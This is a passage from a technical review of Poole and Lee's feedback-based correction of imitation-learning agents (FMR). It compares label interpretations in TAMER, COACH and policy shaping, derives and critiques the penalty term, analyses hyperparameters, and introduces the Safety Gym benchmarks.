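The longest window had the highest success rate and the 600-millisecond window had the lowest misalignment rate, but both leads are uncertain. Each figure comes from only five training runs, and Poole and Lee's standard deviations for success, 0.43 to 0.46, are what one would expect from single episodes that either succeed or fail, so they don't show how much the result would change if the agent were retrained.

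All three windows did better than ReCOIL without labels, which reached the goal in 59 per cent of episodes with a misalignment rate of 0.237. On this route, having labels seems to matter more than timing them exactly, but that may not hold everywhere. The 2021 review describes a test of Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, on an Atari bowling game. Deep TAMER learned well when credit went evenly to everything from 0.28 to 4 seconds before the press, and far worse when the credit followed a gamma distribution.

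Offline training uses existing recordings, so an interface could simply let the evaluator pause, step back and mark the exact action, which live training does not allow. Marking actions this way would take longer per run, but it would remove most of the guesswork about the delay between an action and its judgement.

### Three readings of a label

After a label is attached to an action, an algorithm still needs a definition of "good". Suppose an agent near the corridor entrance can enter, edge along the wall towards the entrance, or turn away, and would act well after any of these choices. The total value of what follows is 10 for entering, 6 for edging along the wall and 2 for turning away.

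**TAMER** reads a label as this long-term value. Zhang and colleagues equate it with the Q-value of the policy the trainer has in mind. The agent fits a function $\hat h(s,a)$ to the labels by minimising the squared error, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$\min_{\hat h}\sum_{(s,a)}\big[\hat h(s,a)-h(s,a)\big]^2,\qquad a=\arg\max_{a'}\hat h(s,a').$$

**COACH** reads a label as an advantage over the agent's current policy. If the agent nearly always turns away, edging along is an improvement of about 4. If the agent nearly always enters, the same move is about 4 worse than usual. COACH skips the fitted function and changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

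$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ h(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

A positive label makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

**Policy shaping** reads a label as evidence about which action is right. Zhang and colleagues describe a version called Advise, which counts the "right" labels for an action in a state, subtracts the "wrong" ones to get $\Delta$, and assumes that each label is correct with probability $C$. The probability that the action is good is then

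$$P_c(a)=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

The algorithm multiplies this by the action's probability under the agent's own policy and rescales the results to sum to 1. If an agent turns away with probability 0.8 and enters with probability 0.2, and its trainer is right 80 per cent of the time, one "wrong" label on turning away lowers the probability of that action to 0.62, and three lower it to 0.11. If $C=0.5$, the trainer is guessing and the labels change nothing.

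The readings disagree most about the mediocre action, edging along the wall:

| Reading | Label if the agent usually turns away | Label if the agent usually enters |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 6 | 6 |
| COACH | +4 | −4 |
| Policy shaping | Wrong | Wrong |

Zhang and colleagues class Advise with methods that treat feedback as reward. Arumugam and colleagues say that policy shaping treats feedback as a label of whether the action was optimal. Their reading fits the formula better, because the formula doesn't sum labels over time. FMR's use of labels is also closest to this reading, since FMR doesn't estimate a value or compare the action with the current policy. Unlike Advise, FMR has no separate parameter for how often the evaluator is wrong.

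How feedback is interpreted also determines what repeated key presses mean. Advise counts three "wrong" labels as three independent judgements, so an irritated evaluator who presses the key three times in a second would have the same effect as three people who agree. COACH adds the presses into one stronger judgement, which seems closer to what the evaluator intends.

TAMER has a different problem with magnitudes. In one demonstration from the robot study, the trainer taught a TAMER robot to stay still near a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it was shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted label for staying below that for moving. COACH avoids this because any positive label makes the action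 more likely. It also learned all five of the study's behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. However, one of COACH's designers did the training, and the comparison was qualitative.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can also settle on a suboptimal policy under some interpretations of the feedback, because it leaves out the discount factor. A corrected version provably converges whether the trainer gives immediate rewards, advantages or judgements of whether an action matches the intended policy. The proof assumes that the agent keeps acting while a perfectly consistent trainer responds, so it does not apply to a fixed set of labels.

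### Judgements depend on the behaviour being watched

The main evidence for COACH's interpretation of feedback is an experiment in which online participants trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, a "good" dog took the best route, and an "alright" dog avoided the green but took a detour. Participants rated every move on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

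Each participant watched three attempts. The first two were bad, alright or good, depending on the group, but the third always followed the alright route. All three groups therefore rated the same first move in the third attempt, and only the dog's history differed. The average rating was +9.8 after two bad attempts, −18.3 after two alright ones and −10.8 after two good ones. The average after two bad attempts differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

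People who had seen worse behavior thus praised the same move that others criticized. The advantage model also predicts that the owners of good dogs should be the harshest critics, but they were not. The result shows that earlier behavior can change whether a label is positive or negative, but not that people compute anything as precise as an advantage.

Relative judgements create a difficulty for offline imitation. When a trainer watches a live agent, "better than usual" means better than that agent usually does, and the labels change as it improves. In the navigation task, the evaluator watches 50 runs that other people recorded. If the labels are relative, they measure improvement over those runs and stay fixed as the learner improves. The evaluator might label a slight move towards the corridor "good" after ten very poor runs, and that label would still encourage the move once the learner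 could do better.

Deep COACH has a milder form of this problem because it reuses labels from earlier in training. It multiplies each old step's contribution by $\pi_{now}(a\mid s)/\pi_{then}(a\mid s)$, the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for how often the agent took the action, but not for what the trainer meant by the label. With recordings of people, the denominator is also missing, because nobody knows how likely a human operator was to make a particular move.

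Poole and Lee's instruction to the evaluator helps because it defines "good" by a fixed route rather than an impression of progress. But the dog trainers also had an explicit goal, and their ratings still shifted. Mixing aligned runs into the replay would regularly remind the evaluator of the standard. Having a second evaluator rate the runs in a different order would show how much the order matters. The problem may also be smaller offline than in the dog experiment, where people believed they were training a learner and had a reason to reward small improvements.

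### Labels from a rule

Poole and Lee generated the locomotion labels from costs to see whether synthetic labels could work where human ones are hard to collect, and whether negative labels are enough on their own. The rules differ by task:

| Task | Steps that get a negative label |
|---|---|
| SlowSwim (Swimmer) | Every step over the speed limit |
| SlowHop (Hopper) | The step where a violation begins and the next 50 |
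| SlowWalk (Walker2D) | Every step over the speed limit, and the 15 steps before a fall |

The hopper's rule produces far fewer labels. A run that stays too fast for 500 steps gets 51 labels instead of 500, all near the point where it went wrong. For the walker, the 15 steps before a fall serve the same purpose as the window before a key press, since the fall itself comes too late to correct. Falling doesn't break the speed limit, so these labels teach the robot to stay upright as well as to slow down. Poole and Lee also gave every step of the walker's aligned demonstrations a positive label because, they say, the walker has 729 possible actions.

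A rule of this kind responds without delay and always applies the same standard, but it can be cruder than a person. A robot that has exceeded the speed limit and begun to brake is still moving too fast, so the dense rule marks the braking as bad. An evaluator following the navigation instructions would have praised the robot for returning to the desired behaviour.

The locomotion results are therefore little evidence of how well FMR works with human labels. A separate limitation is that the labels and the misalignment rate come from the same cost signal. Poole and Lee had made a similar point about another system in their own review, warning that synthetic feedback may give unrepresentative results because real feedback leans towards praise, depends on the policy and changes over time.

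The same review suggests a way for people to label actions without pressing anything. When someone notices an error, an electrode cap can pick up a characteristic brain signal, with a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive one at 200 to 500 milliseconds. In principle, people could label their own demonstrations while recording them, without replaying them afterwards. A classifier has to recognise the signal, and its accuracy varies considerably between people, so the labels would be noisy.

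### Labels from a learned model

Since late 2025, robotics researchers have been using learned models to judge recorded actions on a much larger scale. The best-known example is RECAP, from the company Physical Intelligence, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used to train a vision-language-action model. Such a model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. A person records only whether each attempt succeeded, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. Labels for individual actions come from a value function, in three steps:

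1. Train the value function to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, on a scale from −1 to 0, where 0 is success.
2. Compare its prediction at each recorded step with its prediction some steps later, and subtract the time spent. The result is the action's advantage.
3. Reduce the advantage to a yes-or-no label, and train the policy on all the data with this label as an extra input.

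Suppose a task lasts up to 1,000 steps and the value rises from −0.40 to −0.35 over 25 of them. The robot has made 50 steps' worth of progress in 25 steps, so the advantage is +0.025 and the label is positive. If the value rises only to −0.39, the advantage is −0.015 and the label is negative.

The policy learns what both good and bad actions look like, and receives the "good" label as input at run time. Unlike weighted cloning, this method makes full use of the bad data. If the advantages are accurate, the policy is guaranteed to improve on the one that produced the data, but not to meet the designer's standard. This guarantee suits labels on someone else's behaviour.

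RECAP more than doubled the rate of completed work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. These gains can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the method also collects new attempts and human corrections between rounds of training, which purely offline imitation rules out. Amin and colleagues show the predicted value falling at visible mistakes in one successful and one unsuccessful episode, but two examples are too few to establish an error rate.

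A value function that counts steps to success also doesn't measure how the robot gets there. In the navigation task, it would assign a high value to a shortcut through a hazard. To correct misalignment, it would have to learn from judgements or costs that reflect the designer's constraint.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a study of humanoid robots for shops, computes RECAP-style labels offline, looking 25 steps ahead, and adds them to the robot's instruction as text. It always labels human corrections as positive, regardless of the value function's estimate.

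A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can also supply judgements. *OGPO* (2026) divides failed robot attempts into segments, each with its own subgoal, and shows the model the first, middle and last frames of each segment. The model labels a segment a success if the last frame satisfies the subgoal, and these labels help train a value function. This recovers useful parts of failed attempts, but three frames and a question about the last one give little information about what the robot did between them.

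Labels may also be unnecessary. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) builds a graph of which recorded situations lead towards the goal. Like RECAP, it judges behaviour by progress towards that goal, and it weights each stretch of behaviour accordingly. It reached 91 per cent success on four manipulation tasks after a few rounds.

*CAST* (2025) measured the accuracy of model-made labels, although its labels describe behaviour rather than judge it. A vision-language model wrote instructions to match recorded robot navigation, and about 60 per cent of them were correct, compared with about 70 per cent for invented alternative endings. The model recognised objects and landmarks well but often misjudged how the robot moved in relation to them. In one case it described a robot as following a path that the robot had left, a mistake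 that would matter in the corridor task.

Training on these labels still improved the robot's ability to follow instructions. But noise may do more harm in corrective labels, because a wrong "bad" label pushes the policy away from a correct action, while a wrong description still adds variety to the training data.

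## The penalty that turns judgements into policy corrections

Poole and Lee derive FMR's penalty by comparing the policy with a corrected copy of itself. When the set of actions is finite, the penalty is proportional to the probability of the bad action.

### From a label to a target policy

FMR first gives every action in a labelled state a *temperature* $\tau$. If the recorded action $a$ has label $h$, and $\beta>1$ is a setting, the temperature of action $j$ is

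$$\tau_j=\begin{cases}\beta^{-h} & \text{if } h<0 \text{ and } j=a,\\ \beta^{h} & \text{if } h>0 \text{ and } j\ne a,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A bad label raises the temperature of the recorded action, and a good label raises the temperature of all the others. FMR then divides each action's probability by its temperature and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the *tempered target policy*:

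$$\pi_\tau(a_j\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a_j\mid s)/\tau_j}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_k \pi(a_k\mid s)/\tau_k .$$

Suppose an agent near the corridor entrance turns away with probability 0.5, edges along the wall with probability 0.3 and enters with probability 0.2. With $\beta=10$, one label changes the target as follows:

| Action | Policy | Target after "bad" on turning away | Target after "good" on entering |
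|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Edge along the wall | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Turn away | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The bad label leaves the other two actions in their old proportion without identifying the right one, so edging along the wall gains more probability than entering does.

The name comes from temperature scaling, which divides a network's *logits* by a temperature. Logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. FMR divides the probabilities instead, which is the same as subtracting $\ln\tau$ from the logit. With $\beta=10$, a bad label therefore lowers the logit of the recorded action by 2.30.

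If the learned policy gives an action zero probability, division leaves it at zero, so Poole and Lee assume that the policy gives some probability to every action the person would want.

### From the target to the loss

The next step measures how far the policy is from its target, using the KL divergence with the policy in first place (the "reverse" KL). The policy's own probabilities cancel inside the logarithm:

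$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\tau)=\sum_j \pi(a_j\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a_j\mid s)}{\pi(a_j\mid s)/(\tau_j Z(s))}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log\tau(s,a)]+\log Z(s).$$

Poole and Lee drop $\log Z$ as a constant and add what is left to the imitation loss, with a weight $\alpha>0$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{IL}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D^U}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}[\log\tau(s,a)].$$

Their paper stops at this general form. The simplification that follows is not in it, but it takes only a line of algebra from their definitions. Write $p$ for the policy's probability of the recorded action. With a bad label, only that action has a temperature other than 1, so the expectation has a single term, $p\ln\beta$. With a good label, every other action has temperature $\beta$, and together they have probability $1-p$. One labelled step therefore adds

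$$\alpha\ln\beta\cdot p\quad\text{(bad)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha\ln\beta\cdot(1-p)\quad\text{(good)}.$$

Both equal a constant minus $\alpha\ln\beta\cdot h\,p$. Here $h\,p$ is the policy's expected label for its next action, counting unjudged actions as 0, so minimising the penalty maximises expected immediate feedback. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ affect the loss only through the product $k=\alpha\ln\beta$, the correction strength, so $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=10$ give exactly the same loss as $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=100$. Poole and Lee's defaults, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=10$, give $k=2.30$. When overlapping key presses add up to a label of $-2$, the penalty on that step doubles.

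This makes FMR similar to the two older systems that inspired it, TAMER and COACH. Like TAMER, it maximises one-step feedback, but it doesn't learn to predict that feedback, so it has no prediction for actions nobody judged. Its update, $h\,\nabla\pi(a\mid s)$, is COACH's multiplied by $\pi(a\mid s)$. In COACH, the agent takes likely actions more often, so they get more updates. FMR has no live agent, so the factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives likely actions more weight instead.

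FMR's penalty also shares a known weakness of one-step feedback, which is that it doesn't account for an action's later consequences. In Shah and colleagues' tests, TAMER, which has the same weakness, did poorly when the labels were immediate rewards, while a corrected version of COACH and ordinary Q-learning still found the best policy. With FMR, the evaluator has to consider later consequences when judging an action, and only the imitation algorithm can otherwise account for them.

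### The dropped normaliser

$\log Z$ is not a constant, because $Z$ is a sum over the probabilities of the policy in training. For a bad label, the full divergence is

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\tau)=p\ln\beta+\ln\!\big(1-p+p/\beta\big).$$

At $p=1$ the two terms, $\ln\beta$ and $-\ln\beta$, cancel, so a policy that always takes the bad action has a divergence of zero. Dividing its only nonzero probability by 10 and rescaling gives back the same policy, so it already matches its target.

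| Probability of the bad action | Penalty FMR uses ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=10$) | Full KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.68 | 1.56 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 2.07 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 2.28 | 0.06 |
| 1.00 | 2.30 | 0 |

The full divergence peaks when the bad action's probability is about 0.68, so minimising it above that point would make the action more likely. Poole and Lee's motivation for the penalty is therefore wrong as stated, but the penalty they use doesn't have this fault.

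The omission is justified if the target is held fixed. Suppose that before each training step the algorithm copies the policy, tempers the copy, and treats the result as fixed. $Z$ is then constant, and the gradient of the divergence has two parts, one from $\log(\pi/\pi_{copy})$ and one from $\log\tau$. At the moment of copying, the first part is zero, because the two policies are equal and the changes in a policy's probabilities always sum to zero. The remaining part is exactly the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[\log\tau]$. FMR can therefore be seen as repeatedly copying the current policy, correcting the copy, and taking one step towards it.

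Fine-tuning methods for language models use the same construction, but with a fixed reference policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a unique policy maximises reward $r$ minus the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{ref}$, and that this policy is proportional to $\pi_{ref}\,e^{r}$ when the divergence has weight 1. Setting $r=-\log\tau$ gives FMR's target. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the corresponding identity for a group of sampled answers, with the previous version of the policy as the reference. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) similarly treats an ordinary policy-gradient step as a move towards an improved copy of the current policy, but with the KL divergence in the other direction.

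If training instead held each target fixed until the policy reached it, every round would divide the odds of the bad action by 10. Its probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.47 and then to 0.08. The penalty would keep pushing the probability toward zero, so only the imitation loss would limit how far it falls.

Poole and Lee give a second argument, which compares the policy with the target before rescaling, $\pi/\tau$, and again leaves "const." at the end. Putting $\pi/\tau$ into the ordinary KL formula gives $\mathbb{E}[\log\tau]$ with no additional term. The standard extension of KL to quantities that don't sum to 1 adds a term that depends on the policy. For a bad label, this term reduces the penalty from $2.30p$ to $1.40p$, so the penalty is weaker but still proportional to $p$.

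### What a bad label does to a cloned policy

Behavioural cloning is the easiest algorithm to combine with FMR analytically. The figures below come from minimising the combined loss exactly, for a policy that can set its action probabilities freely in each state. They are not experimental results.

Take a state with only one recorded action, which always has a bad label. Cloning alone would make that action certain. The combined loss is $-\ln p+kp$, and setting its slope $-1/p+k$ to zero gives

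$$p=\frac1k=\frac{1}{2.30}\approx0.43 .$$

If $k$ is 1 or less, the minimum stays at $p=1$ and the label has no lasting effect. At the default strength, the other 57 per cent of the probability goes to actions that nobody demonstrated in that state. The loss doesn't determine which actions receive it, so that depends on how the network generalises. If several actions share the 57 per cent, the bad one may still be the most likely.

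Unlike reweighting methods such as DemoDICE, FMR can therefore reject the only recorded action, but it has nothing to put in its place.

If the recordings also contain a good action, cloning supplies the replacement. Let $f$ be the share of recordings that take the bad action, all with bad labels, while the rest take the good action and have no label. The best $p$ then solves

$$-\frac{f}{p}+\frac{1-f}{1-p}+kf=0 .$$

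| Recordings in the state | No labels | $k=2.30$ | $k=4.61$ | $k=23$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good to one bad | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| One good to five bad | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Bad only | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

At the default strength, the penalty makes the good action more likely than the bad one even when the bad action is five times as common in the recordings. Any strength above 2 keeps the bad action's probability below one half wherever the recordings also contain a good action. Strengths well below 1 reverse the preference only when the bad action has a narrow majority. With $k=0.41$, one of the values Poole and Lee tried, the bad action remains more likely if it makes up more than about 56 per cent of the recordings.

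Even so, the probability left on the bad action adds up over an episode. On the route with three forks, where five recordings in six turn away, the default correction raises a clone's success rate from about 0.5 per cent to about 25 per cent. In the one-to-one case, which is closer to Poole and Lee's training because they repeat the aligned recordings, the rate rises from 12.5 per cent to about 39 per cent. A policy that always takes its most likely action would do much better, because the correction has made the good action the more likely one at every fork.

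Labelling the good action as well lowers the bad action's probability further, from 0.27 to 0.17 in the one-to-one case and from 0.38 to 0.33 in the five-to-one. Poole and Lee attribute the usefulness of positive labels for the walker to its 729 possible actions, but the formula suggests a somewhat different explanation. When training starts, the right action has a probability of about 1/729, and a good label adds only about 0.3 per cent to the push from cloning. The label matters once the action is fairly likely and is competing with other recorded actions.

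Labels on the same action also average out. If a state has only one recorded action and only some recordings of it are labelled bad, the effective strength is $k$ times their share. At the default $k$, the action's probability stays at 1 until that share passes 43 per cent, so a few mistaken key presses don't change it. A stronger correction lowers this threshold to about 4 per cent at $k=23$ and 0.4 per cent at $k=230$, so far fewer labelling mistakes are enough to change the policy.

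The weighted cloning in DemoDICE and ReCOIL changes the balance again. If the algorithm gives the only recorded action a weight $w$, the action's probability settles at $w/k$, or at 1 if $w$ is larger than $k$. A low weight and a bad label reinforce each other. In the one-to-one case, weighting the bad step at 0.2 and the good step at 1 lowers the bad action's probability to 0.17 without a label and 0.06 with one. But a weight above 2.30 on a bad step can override the evaluator where no other action was recorded.

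### The penalty fades when the policy is certain

Training changes a network's logits, and the downward push of the penalty on the bad action's logit is

$$\frac{\partial (kp)}{\partial z_a}=k\,p\,(1-p).$$

At the default strength this is 0.58 when $p=0.5$, 0.21 when $p=0.9$ and 0.02 when $p=0.99$, so the penalty is weakest on the most confident mistakes. It is also weak when the action is already rare and needs little further correction.

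*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version. For a given input, the gradient of expected reward vanishes when the reward hardly varies across the outputs the model is likely to produce, even if all of those outputs are bad. A near-certain policy is a special case. Adam, a standard training method that rescales gradients, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and the affected inputs still contribute almost nothing to it. A short phase of imitation did help in the paper's experiments. On some datasets, imitation on 1 per cent of the inputs was enough for later reward training to reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached after imitation on all of them.

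FMR already includes that remedy when the recordings contain a good alternative. In the one-to-one case with $p=0.99$, the label lowers the bad action's logit by about 0.01, while cloning the good recordings lowers it by about 0.50. If the recordings contain only the bad action, FMR still works when it runs from the start of training, as Poole and Lee run it, because the probability of the bad action rises to 0.43 and stops. Adding the penalty to a finished clone that is already 99.9 per cent certain of the bad action would work very slowly.

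Other penalties avoid the fading but have problems of their own. One penalises the logarithm of the probability, $\ln p$. Another is the *unlikelihood* penalty, $-\ln(1-p)$, which *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) applies to unwanted words. Their downward pushes on the logit, at strength 1, compare as follows:

| Penalty | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.50$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
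| Log-probability, $\ln p$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| FMR, $p$ | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Unlikelihood, $-\ln(1-p)$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The log-probability penalty has no lower limit, and it pushes hardest on actions that the policy already makes very unlikely. Training on a recorded dataset repeats the same bad examples, so the push never ends. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that this drives logits towards minus infinity and eventually ruins the model. Its method, TOPR, imitates good responses as usual and multiplies the push on bad ones by $\pi/\mu$, capped at 1, where $\mu$ is the response's probability under the policy that produced the data. Below the cap, the push on bad responses is FMR's gradient divided by $\mu$. On a set of school mathematics problems, TOPR kept improving the model as it moved away from its training data, while training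 with the log-probability penalty made the model substantially worse. FMR doesn't need $\mu$, which is unknown when the data are recordings of people.

Unlikelihood pushes hardest on confident mistakes, which FMR can't do, but it pushes just as hard on confident correct actions that were wrongly labelled bad. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) calls it catastrophic for language models because it punishes near-certain punctuation and spaces that happen to appear in flawed answers. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) traces the instability to a factor $p/(1-p)$ in the push on the other outputs, where $p$ is the probability of the penalised output. That factor grows without limit, but it multiplies probabilities that add up to $1-p$, so the total push on the other outputs is $p$, which never exceeds 1. The more serious problem is probably the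 strong push on the wrong targets. In the navigation task, a 600-millisecond label window would create such targets if it included some correct steps.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, provide the best evidence that FMR's form of penalty can work by itself. They trained a language model on mathematics problems using only its wrong answers, with a penalty equal to the probability of each word in them. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 63.2 to 75.7 per cent, close to the 76.6 per cent of a standard method that learns from both right and wrong answers. They consider it an advantage that the penalty's effect fades at high probabilities, because this protects basic language skills. They also show that the penalty raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to how likely these already are. This works when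 the model already gives the right answer a reasonable probability. A policy trained from scratch on 60 recordings has much less prior knowledge to draw on, so the imitation loss is more important in FMR.

### Entropy

Poole and Lee describe FMR as human-controlled entropy regularisation, but their paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. In the main text and the conclusion, negative feedback raises a policy's entropy and positive feedback lowers it. In an appendix that maps the entropy of trained ReCOIL policies, the effects are reversed.

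Neither rule holds in general, because a bad label raises the policy's entropy if the policy favours the bad action and lowers it otherwise. In the cloning example where five recordings in six took the bad action, the label lowers that action's probability from 0.83 to 0.38 and raises entropy from 0.45 to 0.66. In the example where the two actions were equally common, the label lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.27 and entropy from 0.69 to 0.59.

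With more than two actions, the dividing line depends on the whole distribution. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that lowering a single logit slightly raises entropy if the action's probability is above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the current entropy, and lowers it otherwise. A real training step moves the other logits too. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) works out the change for that case. Applied to a bad label, its formula says that entropy rises only if

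$$p\,(H+\ln p)>\sum_j p_j^2\,(H+\ln p_j).$$

The two tests can give different predictions. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.86 and $e^{-H}$ is 0.42. The single-logit rule predicts that a bad label on the second action will raise entropy, but the full rule correctly predicts that entropy will fall, because most of the probability removed from the second action goes to the action that was already the most likely.

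Experiments with language models are consistent with this. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) finds that penalising likely outputs tends to raise entropy, while penalising unlikely ones lowers it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training only on wrong answers kept entropy close to its original level, while training only on right answers made it drop quickly.

The appendix could therefore be accurate about negative labels, because ReCOIL already makes many bad actions unlikely, and making them even less likely would lower entropy. The statement about positive labels is harder to explain and may be a mistake. The maps also average over whole areas of the arena and over five trained policies, so they can't isolate the effect of a label in one state.

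Poole and Lee support the comparison by noting that setting $\tau=\pi$ turns the penalty into ordinary entropy regularisation, which is correct because $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi]$ is the negative entropy. But in FMR the temperatures come from labels, not the policy, so the penalty reduces the expected number of bad actions, and any change in entropy is a side effect.

### Applying the penalty to a critic

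IQ-Learn has only a *critic*, a network that scores actions, and no separate policy network. Poole and Lee apply FMR to it by passing the scores through a softmax and penalising the resulting probabilities. This fits IQ-Learn well because its policy is already the softmax of its scores. For DemoDICE and ReCOIL, which train both a critic and an *actor* (the policy network), they apply the penalty to both networks.

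The scale of the scores is a problem because the penalty weakens as the bad action's lead grows. If the bad action leads its only rival by 1 point, its softmax probability is 0.73, and the default penalty pushes with a force of 0.45. With a lead of 5 points the force is 0.015, and with a lead of 20 it is practically zero. Poole and Lee warn that large values probably limit what FMR can do here. Dividing the scores by a constant first would help, but it would add another setting to tune.

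The penalty's pushes on the scores in one state also add up to zero, because it raises the alternatives as it lowers the bad action. It therefore trains the critic to rank that action below the others, but doesn't directly teach it that the whole state is bad. If the critic needs to avoid a region, it has to learn that from the recordings.

### The version for continuous actions

All of Poole and Lee's tasks use a finite list of actions. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, they propose a single rule, $\tau^{gen}=\beta^{-h}$, which always applies to the recorded action. A bad label works as before, but a good label now gives the recorded action a temperature below 1 and changes its penalty from $k(1-p)$ to $-kp$.

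With a finite list of actions, $-kp$ and $k(1-p)$ differ only by the constant $k$, so they have the same gradient. For the swimmer and the hopper, which have no positive labels, the formulas are identical. Poole and Lee therefore ran the same algorithm twice when they compared the two versions on all five tasks and found negligible differences. The comparison gives no evidence about continuous actions, although they took it as a sign that FMR will extend easily to them.

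Continuous actions raise problems that this test could not detect. Any exact steering angle has probability zero, so a label on one angle contributes nothing to $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log\tau]$ unless it also covers nearby angles, and someone has to decide how near. Using the probability density instead of the probability avoids that choice, but a density has no upper limit, so the loss can fall indefinitely as the policy narrows around a single recorded angle. For a Gaussian policy centred on a good action, the density at that action is about 4 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and about 40 when it is 0.01. The density also depends on the units, so the same $k$ would have a different effect in degrees than in radians.

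The duplicate runs still give a rough measure of noise. Misalignment rates differ by up to 0.020 between the two versions, and success rates and normalised returns differ by up to 0.011. If both sets used the same random seeds, independent runs would probably differ by more.

### Tests of the settings

Poole and Lee varied $\beta$ with $\alpha=1$, and $\alpha$ with $\beta=10$, on the wall-hugging route (PathBB) with ReCOIL and a data ratio of 10-50. They report these as two separate searches. Since only the product matters, all seven settings belong on one scale:

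| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Correction strength, $\alpha\ln\beta$ | Success rate | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.506 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.592 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.708 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.191 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.709 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 10 | 23 | 0.672 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 10 | 230 | 0.510 | 0.074 |

Success is highest at penalty strengths between 2.3 and 6.9, and hardly changes within that range. The two weakest penalties do no better than ReCOIL without labels, which has a 59 per cent success rate. This fits the cloning calculation, in which strengths below 1 cannot overturn a clear majority of bad recordings, although the comparison is only approximate because of ReCOIL's weights.

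Misalignment mostly falls as the penalty gets stronger. It is lowest at a strength of 230, but success drops back to 51 per cent there. At that strength the imitation loss has little influence, and an agent can avoid most bad actions without learning to reach the goal. Labelling mistakes may also contribute, because very few are needed to rule out a correct action when the penalty is this strong.

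The misalignment rate is 0.191 at strength 4.6 but about 0.10 at the settings on either side, and nothing in the loss changes abruptly between them. The gap is far larger than the differences between the duplicate runs, but with five training runs per setting, a single bad run could account for it. If so, a difference of 0.09 between two methods on this route could also be due to one run.

Poole and Lee chose their default using this route and data ratio, then reported results for the same combination, so those results may slightly overstate performance. This is a small concern because success stays about level across a wide range of values. They kept the default for every other task except the walker, where $\alpha=2$ doubles the strength to 4.6, the same value that gave the odd result here.

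## Safety Gym and its conversion into a test of alignment

Poole and Lee ran their experiments in modified environments from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Both benchmarks are designed for reinforcement learning, where an agent tries to earn reward while keeping its costs below a limit. Poole and Lee instead used the cost to score agents that had learned only from recordings.

### Safety Gym

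OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 environments with constraints. It also describes nine without constraints, which are for checking whether an algorithm can do the task at all.

Each environment has one of three robots. Point turns and moves forwards or backwards, Car steers with two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. The robot has to reach a goal area, press the highlighted button or push a box into a goal area. Each time it succeeds, the environment sets a new goal, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

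The objects to avoid include hazards (circles on the floor that the robot can drive over), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving "gremlins". The robot senses them through a simulated lidar, which gives separate readings for each kind of object. A designer can therefore hide the hazards from the agent by leaving out their readings. The layout changes randomly at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one path.

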